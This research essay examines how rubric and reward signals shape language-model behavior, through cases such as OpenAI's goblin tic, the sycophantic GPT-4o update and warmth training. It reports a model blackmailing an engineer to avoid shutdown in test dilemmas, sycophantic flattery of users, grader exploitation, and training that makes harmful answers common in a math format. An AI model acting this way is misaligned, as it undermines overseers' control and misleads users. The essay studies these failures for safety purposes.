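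Correlation is the easiest to calculate. Suppose one training step multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for the prompt and η is a small number. The average of any other trait t then changes by:

$$\Delta \bar{t} \;=\; \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,t)$$

Training makes a trait more common if the trait tends to occur with high reward, even if no criterion mentions it. Suppose 40 percent of essays end with a personal reason, and 75 percent of those essays and 5 percent of the rest include an invented relative. Then 33 percent of all essays include an invented relative. Training that makes every essay end with a personal reason could raise this to 75 percent.

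A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change in how it writes essays can also change how it writes lab reports. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately.

### OpenAI's goblins

All three effects seem to have contributed to one harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

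The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis connected it to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting gave the model extra instructions, including one to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

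The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. Its researchers compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for other outputs on the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, which is the kind of correlation the formula describes.

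OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing this.

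In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which outputs with the tic become training examples, which make the tic more likely. As a stopgap, it added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

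OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was a written rubric or a learned reward model. If it was a rubric, a criterion about playful language probably rewarded goblins without mentioning them. The developer could have added a criterion against goblins, but only after noticing them. If it was a learned reward model, whoever labeled its data may have liked creature metaphors, and correcting the model would probably have required new labels. The audit works in both cases because it needs only outputs and their scores. Spillover and reuse happen after a response has been scored, so a written criterion protects against them no better than a learned reward model does.

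### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, aggregate feedback contributed to a much more serious side effect. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like a preference label, a thumbs-up records approval without a reason, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

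For example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still scores 0.4 higher overall. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. The same can happen in a rubric, because a new criterion can outweigh the existing ones.

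OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

Written criteria might well have helped here. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a rubric based on it could have penalized flattery and given the developers a score to monitor. A rubric can do this only for problems that somebody has foreseen, and nobody writing a specification would have thought to mention goblins.

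### Training for warmth

OpenAI worked out both explanations after the fact. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instead changed one trait deliberately and measured what else changed. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer versions.

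All five models became less accurate. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7.4 points |
| admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| sadness | 11.9 points |
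| a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 points |
| a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors by training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The change in these models' error rates ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13. Warm responses were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

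Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The training examples were meant to preserve the facts, and the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals. So the link between warmth and error probably came mostly from what the models had learned earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften or avoid hard truths to preserve a relationship, so warmth and a reluctance to contradict may occur together in the text that models learn from.

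This experiment used imitation rather than a reward, and no other goal competed with the warm style. A rubric could reward accuracy alongside warmth, which resembles a remedy that Ibrahim and colleagues propose but didn't test. The training prompts would need to include messages from sad and mistaken users, since a rubric applied only to neutral questions would miss the cases where accuracy suffered most.

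### Links from earlier training

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier training text can create such links. They invented a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. A language model wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and fiction. The researchers trained models to predict these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages, and then trained them on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the rubber-duck style.

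After both stages of training, the models urged users to let their friendships fade, which the second stage never targeted. Across three invented characters and two models, the untargeted behavior appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses to questions designed to elicit it. It appeared in no responses after training on the documents alone, and training on the question-and-answer pairs alone didn't produce it either. A developer who tested the model between the two stages would therefore have found nothing wrong.

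The links were fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues instead trained one of the models on a similar behavior, such as explaining science like a teacher, the unwanted behavior appeared in at most 10 percent of responses. Links could also form chains. After the researchers added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, training on the rubber-duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64 percent of responses, although no document mentioned ducks and whisky together.

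These documents were unusually explicit about how preferences were connected. For a character who loved owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents even said that anyone who did not love owls did not love acacia trees either. Ordinary text rarely states such connections, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in realistic training at large scale.

The result still makes Anthropic's worry about narrow rules more plausible. If a model was trained on many accounts of people who recommend professional help mainly to protect themselves, rewarding it for always recommending help could bring out other self-protective behavior. The effect would depend on the model's earlier training as well as the criterion. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained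 on documents about different specifications. So a criterion that had no side effects on one model may have some on another.

### How well developers can contain a change

Off-target effects aren't always large. Gaebler and colleagues steered models by changing the weights on rubric items, and varied political lean and helpfulness together to see whether adjusting one affected the other. Changing the political weight had little effect on how harmful the responses were. Raising the helpfulness weight mostly preserved the models' order from liberal to conservative, but it made some of them more liberal, especially the Gemma version with a strong conservative weight. The researchers expected some interaction because views about politics and harm overlap.

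General knowledge scores varied little across the weight settings. On a test of instruction following, the steered versions of Gemma generally scored higher than the original model, while the steered versions of Qwen and GPT-OSS scored lower than their original models.

This is the best evidence here for the precision claim, but it tests only a small part of that claim. With 89 active rubric items, there are 7,832 possible cases where changing one item's weight could affect the behavior another item describes, and the check covered one pair of broad traits. The researchers also took a fifth of the training examples from a general instruction-following collection to preserve other abilities. The fixed pool of responses made accidental changes less likely too. Each of the two ability tests had 200 questions, so a score near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

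In reinforcement learning, penalizing a behavior outside the context where it is rewarded may help keep it from spreading. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS 20B for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests in the math format, up from 8 percent. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, and barely for plain requests or those that began with "Hypothetically".

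OpenAI doesn't mention a comparable penalty for Nerdy language in ordinary responses. Written criteria make such a penalty easy to add. For example, developers can reward an essay for ending with a personal reason and penalize a lab report for doing the same. But they can only penalize spillover they think to look for.

### When training changes too little

Training can also fail to generalize beyond its examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude's misconduct in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misconduct in the test dilemmas fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the example responses also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times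 as much data.

Training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Another dataset, less similar to the original test, consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. It matched the best result on that test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered, because the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent when the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution.

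Most of these experiments used imitation, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. If a developer had applied the criterion "does not blackmail anyone" to the near-copies, blackmail would have fallen and other behaviors would not have changed, consistent with the precision claim. But the developer wanted a model that behaves well in general, and blackmail was only one symptom of a broader problem.

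The problem extends beyond one test. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The effects of broader training may not last if a later reward favors the opposite behavior. Khursheed and colleagues first taught some models a constitution with a rule against causing harm, then rewarded them for harmful answers in the math format. These models learned the harmful behavior more slowly than the others, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful.

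### Testing the behavior as well as the reward

A precise criterion defines exactly what earns points, but its wording doesn't show whether the model will generalize from it too broadly or too narrowly. A developer has to test the trained model to find out. Tests that measured only the target behavior on familiar prompts would have missed nearly every problem described above.

| Test | What it can reveal |
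|---|---|
| Train with and without the criterion, keeping everything else the same | whether the criterion caused a change |
| Measure the target behavior on unfamiliar kinds of prompt | learning that is too narrow |
| Measure it where the developer doesn't want it | spillover |
| Measure other behaviors with sad, mistaken or angry users | side effects that standard tests miss |
| Compare how often words and phrases appear before and after training | habits that nobody thought to test for |
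| Repeat the tests on the next model | reuse of old outputs |

Before training, a developer can also check for side effects with little effort by instructing the model to show the target behavior and looking for other changes. Telling a model that had read about Ducky to explain science in the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in 45 percent of responses. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, instructions to be warm also made models less accurate, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than after training. Finding no other changes is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

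Rare habits take far more data to detect. Suppose a word appears in one of every 10,000 responses and then becomes 175 percent more common, as "goblin" did. A developer would need about 49,000 responses from each model for the expected difference in frequency to be twice its standard error. Checking 10,000 words by that standard would also produce hundreds of false alarms. OpenAI can draw on ChatGPT's traffic for a search like this, but a researcher who reads 200 responses would probably not see the word at all.

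## Inspecting why a reward was given

OpenAI's audit identified the reward that favored goblins, but OpenAI hasn't said what in that reward favored them. According to the auditability claim, written criteria make the reason plain to anyone who has the criteria, the verdicts and the weights. Four separate questions are involved:

- Reading: can a person read the criteria?
- Tracing: can a person work out the score from the verdicts and weights?
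- Correctness: do the verdicts describe the response accurately?
- Completeness: does the list contain everything that the reward favors?

A score can do well on reading and tracing and badly on correctness and completeness. Suppose the forum moderator asks again whether the post counts as hate speech, and the model replies, "Yes, and posts like this one drive people off a forum." The developer adds the three criteria to the score of a learned reward model, as Mu and colleagues did:

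| Part of the reward | Recorded verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "refuses" (weight −2) | no | 0 |
| "judgmental" (weight −1) | yes | −1 |
| "long" (weight −0.5) | no | 0 |
| Learned reward model | none | 1.1 |
| Total | | 0.1 |

The developer can read every criterion and check the addition. But the grader was wrong to call the reply judgmental, because the reply criticizes only the post, not the request or the user's values. The criteria also don't account for the 1.1 points from the learned reward model.

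Dropping the learned reward model wouldn't guarantee that the written criteria list everything training rewards. If the grader regularly mistakes a stern tone for a judgmental one, training will favor a cheerful tone, even though nobody wrote a criterion about cheerfulness.

### Labels that anyone can recompute

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, took tracing about as far as it can go. Their method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, produces preference labels instead of scores, but written rules decide which response wins. It has four steps:

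1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, fills in a form about the request. It picks one of ten topics, such as self-harm or "benign", and answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asks how to do something.
2. The model answers four yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it is mainly a refusal.
3. Eight handwritten rules turn these answers into a verdict on each response. For example, a refusal on a benign topic is an "unjustified refusal".
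4. A program compares the two verdicts using a fixed order, which runs from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

Only the first two steps need a language model. The system stores the model's answers, so anyone with the records can repeat the remaining steps exactly. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 of their training labels this way.

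In one example, a user asked for examples of dull and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One response supplied them and the other declined to discuss legal advertising. The records classify the topic as benign, identify only one response as a refusal, and list the two rules that applied. Someone who disagrees with the label can point to the recorded answer, rule or ranking they think should change.

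Lyu and Rahmani also checked the rules for conflicts with Z3, a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can ever hold together. The eight rules form 28 pairs, 25 of which lead to different verdicts. Z3 proved that the two rules in each of these 25 pairs can never apply to the same response. No such proof is available for a rubric in ordinary language. But the proof doesn't show that the rules are sensible or cover every case, and 476 of the 5,120 combinations of answers the form allows match no rule.

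The forum request falls into one of these gaps. Its topic is hate and harassment, and the moderator neither mentions study or research nor asks how to do something. The outcome for the original two responses depends on what the model writes on the form:

| Recorded about the request | Response A (refuses) | Response B (answers) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither research nor a method | no rule applies | no rule applies | none |
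| research only | unjustified refusal | helpful compliance | B preferred |
| asks for a method | justified refusal | harmful compliance | A preferred |

If the model misclassifies the question as a request for a method, the rules favor the response that refuses and lectures. Anyone who recomputes the label will get the same wrong result.

### When a reproducible label is wrong

Lyu and Rahmani make this distinction themselves and measured correctness separately. Six people filled in the request part of the form for 200 requests, and their most common answer served as the reference. Where the model returned a usable form and the reference wasn't tied, the model matched the reference 100 percent of the time on whether a request was fictional, 94 percent on whether it asked for a method, 78 percent on whether it mentioned study or research, and 76 percent on whether it asked for explicit steps.

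The model's errors on explicit steps were all false positives. It marked a request for steps in 43 cases where the reference had none. When a request for steps concerns a sensitive topic, the rules count an otherwise good answer as harmful compliance, so this error pushes toward refusal. The reference is also imperfect, since the six people often disagreed, especially about study and research.

The model returned a usable form for 192 of the 200 requests, or 96 percent, but all eight failures were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm. Instead of filling in the form, the model declined to provide self-harm content and encouraged the reader to seek help. That might be a good reply to a person in distress, but it left more than a third of the self-harm requests without a label.

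The labels also depend on which model fills in the form. When Lyu and Rahmani used GLM-4.5-Air for the request part, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared. With a Mistral model, 396 stayed the same, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared. These changes show that readable rules don't determine the label by themselves. They aren't error rates, because any of the models could be right.

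Storing the answers exposed a flaw that would have been hard to find if the model had returned only a verdict. An earlier version generated a new description of the request for each response, and in 291 of 481 pairs the two descriptions differed. After Lyu and Rahmani made both responses share one description, 65 of the 465 labels reversed.

Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma 4 12B on 443 of the pairs, once with the rule-based labels and once with labels from Llama acting directly as a judge. The first version refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, and the second refused 45.6 percent. Both refused about 85 percent of toxic requests. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the rules, because the rule-based method selected the pairs. Lyu and Rahmani also didn't test whether people find more mistakes when they have the records, the benefit an auditor would care about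 most.

### Consistent graders can still be wrong

Running a grader again tests only its consistency. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave AI graders the same comparisons several times and also swapped the order of the two responses. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for self-agreement, where 1 is perfect, but chose the response in its favored position about 69 percent of the time. An unbiased grader would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and chose its favored position about 63 percent of the time.

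These were two of the 16 graders that Norman and colleagues tested for both properties. The best graders had almost no position bias, and a developer can detect this bias by swapping the order of the responses. Some graders are inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped 13.6 percent of the time on average at a setting that adds randomness to the grader's output.

A grader that checks one response against a criterion can't be biased by the order of responses, but it can have other biases. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels while keeping each level's description. This should make no difference once the scores are converted back, but it affected every tested grader to some degree.

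Asking a different model for a second opinion helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI verdicts on single criteria with human labels. On health conversations, the graders were right 70 to 80 percent of the time. One of them, Jev, is a classifier that returns only probabilities. When three language models judged the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96 percent of their verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about half expected from independent errors.

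If each verdict is 80 percent likely to be correct and errors are independent, all ten verdicts behind a ten-criterion score would be correct only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The figure would be higher if errors clustered in the same responses. An auditor could trace exactly how each score was computed and still find at least one wrong verdict in most of the records.

Agreement between graders is also a poor indicator of how easily a model could exploit them. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had a language model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. These attempts succeeded 46.4 percent of the time. After the researchers edited the criteria, the rate fell to 36.0 percent, but agreement barely moved, from 0.531 to 0.519. A developer who monitored only agreement would have missed both the original weakness and the improvement.

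### Finding the reasons in preference data

A developer can search preference labels for patterns that suggest the reasons behind them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues did this for seven datasets. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference using about four of 32 features.

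A language model then looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A second model tested the description on other pairs. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
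| Arena (users of a public chatbot comparison site) | refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harm) | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Movva and colleagues used their short, readable list of features to predict which response people chose. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 and a learned reward model averaged 0.766. The researchers calculated that the features account for 67 percent of the reward model's gain over guessing (the two averages alone give 65 percent), which leaves about a third unexplained.

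Many of the refusals in the Arena data were correct responses to toxic requests, and users had chosen the unsafe alternative. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), and its other abilities didn't measurably decline. Nobody had to suspect the problem beforehand, because the method doesn't start from a list of features to look for.

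However, a readable description can mislead. In the sustainability result, raters may have disliked irrelevant advice rather than been hostile to environmental concerns, because when the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. The features correlate with raters' choices but don't prove what caused them.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* turns preference labels into something closer to a rubric. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to propose principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar principles, kept one from each group, and tested how well each predicted the labels. The best ones formed a short constitution, which a language model then used to judge new pairs.

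With 65 training pairs of ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o did about as well with the constitution as without it. This is weak evidence that the principles explained anything, since GPT-4o already shared those preferences. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o agreed with 66 percent of the reversed labels with a constitution and 27 percent without one, so the principles did carry information. Findeis and colleagues call the constitution "lossy" and not unique, meaning that it leaves things out and that a different list of principles might fit the data equally well. According to Movva and colleagues, it also missed the Arena users' preference for unsafe answers.

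### Testing a learned reward model directly

Explaining the labels doesn't fully explain the reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small reward model in *SEAL*, trained partly on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. Other features being equal, the model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text, as its developers would have wanted. But in 26 percent of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. Some of those labels may have been mistakes, since GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with them too.

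Researchers can also probe the network directly, without the labels. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 of them, depending on its vocabulary.

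Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results, with "love" scoring highest in one and "freedom" in the other. The lowest scores went mainly to violent and offensive words in one model and to fragments of code in the other. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appeared mostly in rejected, unsafe responses, so the models learned to penalize the words themselves. A developer would never have written that criterion, and might not have found it by reading individual labels. However, the search covers only very short answers to a few questions, and training rewards whole responses.

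A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. Fully understanding the preference data would therefore explain only part of the reward.

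### Where an AI grader brings the opacity back

A developer can read written criteria and correct a bad one before anyone has graded a response. With preference labels, the developer has to collect the data before explaining it, and the explanation is partial. With a reward model, the developer can still do this before reinforcement learning begins, as the relabeled Arena data show, and needn't wait for the trained model to misbehave.

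Much of this advantage depends on who applies the criteria. An AI grader is a neural network, like a learned reward model, so people can read the criteria but not how the grader interprets them. The grader also brings leanings from its earlier training. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that switching the model could change a grader's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, although they consider such graders broadly trustworthy in aggregate.

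The problem is worst when a grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best-performing method. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure it: the grader scores each criterion and also gives an overall verdict, and a regression estimates how much of the variation in the overall verdicts the criterion scores explain. The share explained ranged from 10 percent for one model to 74 percent for another. With the 10 percent model, someone who read the rubric would know very little about what earned a high score.

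A weighted sum avoids this because it depends only on the verdicts and weights. But unlisted preferences can still affect the verdicts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that AI graders often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and warns that their output can look plausible when it is wrong. Asking the grader to explain a verdict therefore does not replace checking the verdict.

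People can easily check separate verdicts, such as whether a response refuses, by reading the response. They can't tell whether a learned reward model's score of 1.4 is right, only whether the model ranks responses as people do. If people check 400 verdicts on one criterion and find 40 mistakes, a developer can estimate that the error rate is about 10 percent, give or take 3 points.

In the forum example, the developer would need such checks for "refuses" and "judgmental", but not for the word count.

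## Separate scores as a diagnostic during training

A developer who has checked the grader can also use its separate verdicts while training is still running. Suppose the developer of the forum model records how often its responses refuse, judge the user or exceed 200 words, and calculates the average reward with the same weights as before. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

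| Training step | "refuses" (−2) | "judgmental" (−1) | "long" (−0.5) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | −1.20 |
| 100 | 10% | 20% | 60% | −0.70 |
| 200 | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.60 |

The average reward rises throughout, so someone who saw only that column would be satisfied. The other columns show that the model has nearly stopped refusing and lecturing but now writes a long answer almost every time. If the training program stores the verdicts for each response, the developer can read some of the long responses and decide whether to raise the penalty for length.

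In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe training a model to reason in Greek. They first limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which cut off about 90 percent of them. Truncated responses earned nothing for correctness, so the run improved only the rewards for finishing within the limit and using the requested format. In such a run, the total reward can rise even though the model isn't getting better at solving problems.

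### Learning separate scores from preference labels

A reward fitted to preference labels can have separate parts too. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model score each response on 13 features, including factuality, readability and whether it gave enough detail. They added the response's length and fitted one weight per feature to people's choices:

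$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_c \lambda_c\,[\,r_c(y_1)-r_c(y_2)\,]}}$$

Here r_c is a response's score on feature c and λ_c is that feature's fitted weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum as the score. People write the features and fit the weights to the labels.

In the fairest comparison, the same three-billion-parameter model scored the features and served as the basis for an ordinary reward model. Claude 2 compared the highest-scoring of 16 responses under each reward with a random response. On one dataset, it preferred the compositional model's top response to the random one 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the ordinary model's. On a second dataset, the figures were 58 and 56 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

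The fitted weights are readable but don't always explain much. When GPT-3.5 scored the features, the largest weight was on "helpfulness", which shows little more than that people prefer better answers. When the smaller model scored them, helpfulness wasn't among the top three, although Go and colleagues report that the order of the weights was mostly consistent.

ArmoRM, one of the learned reward models in the checklist experiment, came a year later. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes freezing an existing reward model and training one extra layer to predict separate ratings. ArmoRM has 19 such ratings, according to *reward-lens* (2026), and a second network sets their weights for each prompt. Varying the weights suits a behavior like refusing, which is right for some requests and wrong for others, but it leaves no single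 list of weights to read. Training ArmoRM also requires people or models to rate responses on each quality, which costs more than collecting preference labels.

Concept-bottleneck reward models, a more recent form, first predict a set of named qualities and then calculate the reward from those predictions alone. QA-LIGN (2025) starts from written principles, and Gaebler and colleagues group it with methods in which people set the weights by hand.

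In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) attached a sparse autoencoder to a language model, fitted a weight for each of the autoencoder's features to ordinary preference labels, and then had GPT-4o describe the features. This method needs neither separate ratings nor a list of criteria written in advance. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to calculations and programming. In the larger of their two models, up to 192 of about 65,000 features contribute to each score, so a full breakdown is far longer than a typical rubric.

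### A positive weight on sycophancy

Readable weights are most useful when one of them is plainly wrong. Gaebler and colleagues found an example when they fitted rewards to three models' rankings of responses. Each model was given Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, before it ranked the responses. Yet the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings put a positive weight on sycophancy, so deferring to the user's opinion raised a response's reward. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

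The researchers measured sycophancy by asking a model to rate the same text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked it and again after the user said they disliked it. If a poem gets a 4 in the first case and a 3 in the second, the gap is 1. To reduce the gap, they subtracted a penalty from the fitted reward:

$$r' \;=\; r_0 \;-\; \beta\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{toward}} + g_{\text{away}})$$

One g score measures how far a response shifts toward the user's opinion, and the other measures how far it shifts away. Without the second score, a model could increase its reward by contradicting every user. The term σ puts the penalty on the same scale as the original reward r₀, and β sets the penalty's strength.

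As β increased, the gap shrank substantially in all three models. The models were trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments, which the training didn't include. With the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models tested for comparison. The trained models remained somewhat sensitive to the user's opinion, partly because the grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

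The penalty also helped Qwen and GPT-OSS, whose fitted weights hadn't rewarded sycophancy. A weight with the right sign therefore doesn't show that the trained model is free of the behavior.

The meaning of a weight also depends on what its score measures. The first version of the sycophancy item checked for features such as praise, which a good poem may deserve. A positive weight could therefore have meant only that better work received more praise. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this problem by switching to a comparison with and without the user's opinion.

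### Different weights that fit the same labels

Preference labels can't separate two criteria that always occur together, and a few exceptions may not help much. Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference labels and two criteria, "friendly" and "agrees with the user". In 990 of the pairs, one response meets both criteria and the other meets neither, and raters choose the first 73 percent of the time. In the other ten pairs, both responses disagree with the user and only one is friendly, and raters choose the friendly one seven times.

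| | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|
| "friendly" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "agrees with the user" | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicted choices in the 990 pairs | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted choices in the ten pairs | 6.2 of 10 | 8.2 of 10 |
| Chance of exactly seven in the ten pairs | 23% | 18% |

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so they give the same prediction for the 990 pairs. The other ten pairs provide little evidence for choosing between them. Yet a reader would conclude from weights A that raters reward agreement, and from weights B that they penalize it.

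The choice of weights matters once the trained model can write a friendly response that disagrees. Under weights A, this response earns 0.5 and a friendly response that agrees earns 1, so training favors agreement. Under weights B, the response that disagrees earns 1.5 and the one that agrees still earns 1, so training favors disagreement.

With 100 pairs of the rare kind, the two sets would predict 62 and 82 choices of the friendly response, which is enough to tell them apart. A developer who can't collect such pairs can at least check how often any two criteria occur apart before interpreting their weights. Partly for this reason, Go and colleagues advise against using features that overlap too much. They also found that two compositional models fitted to different halves of the data gave similar scores, but weights A and B would also give similar scores on most pairs.

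The same caution applies to the Gemma result. The researchers estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and some of the positive weight on sycophancy may reflect another quality that often accompanies it. The penalty was still a sensible correction, because its effect on the trained model didn't depend on what produced the original weight.

### What a sign constraint can fix

A developer often knows whether a weight should be positive or negative but not how large it should be. The fitting procedure can enforce the sign by allowing only zero or positive weights on desirable behaviors and only zero or negative weights on undesirable ones. The labels then determine the size of each weight.

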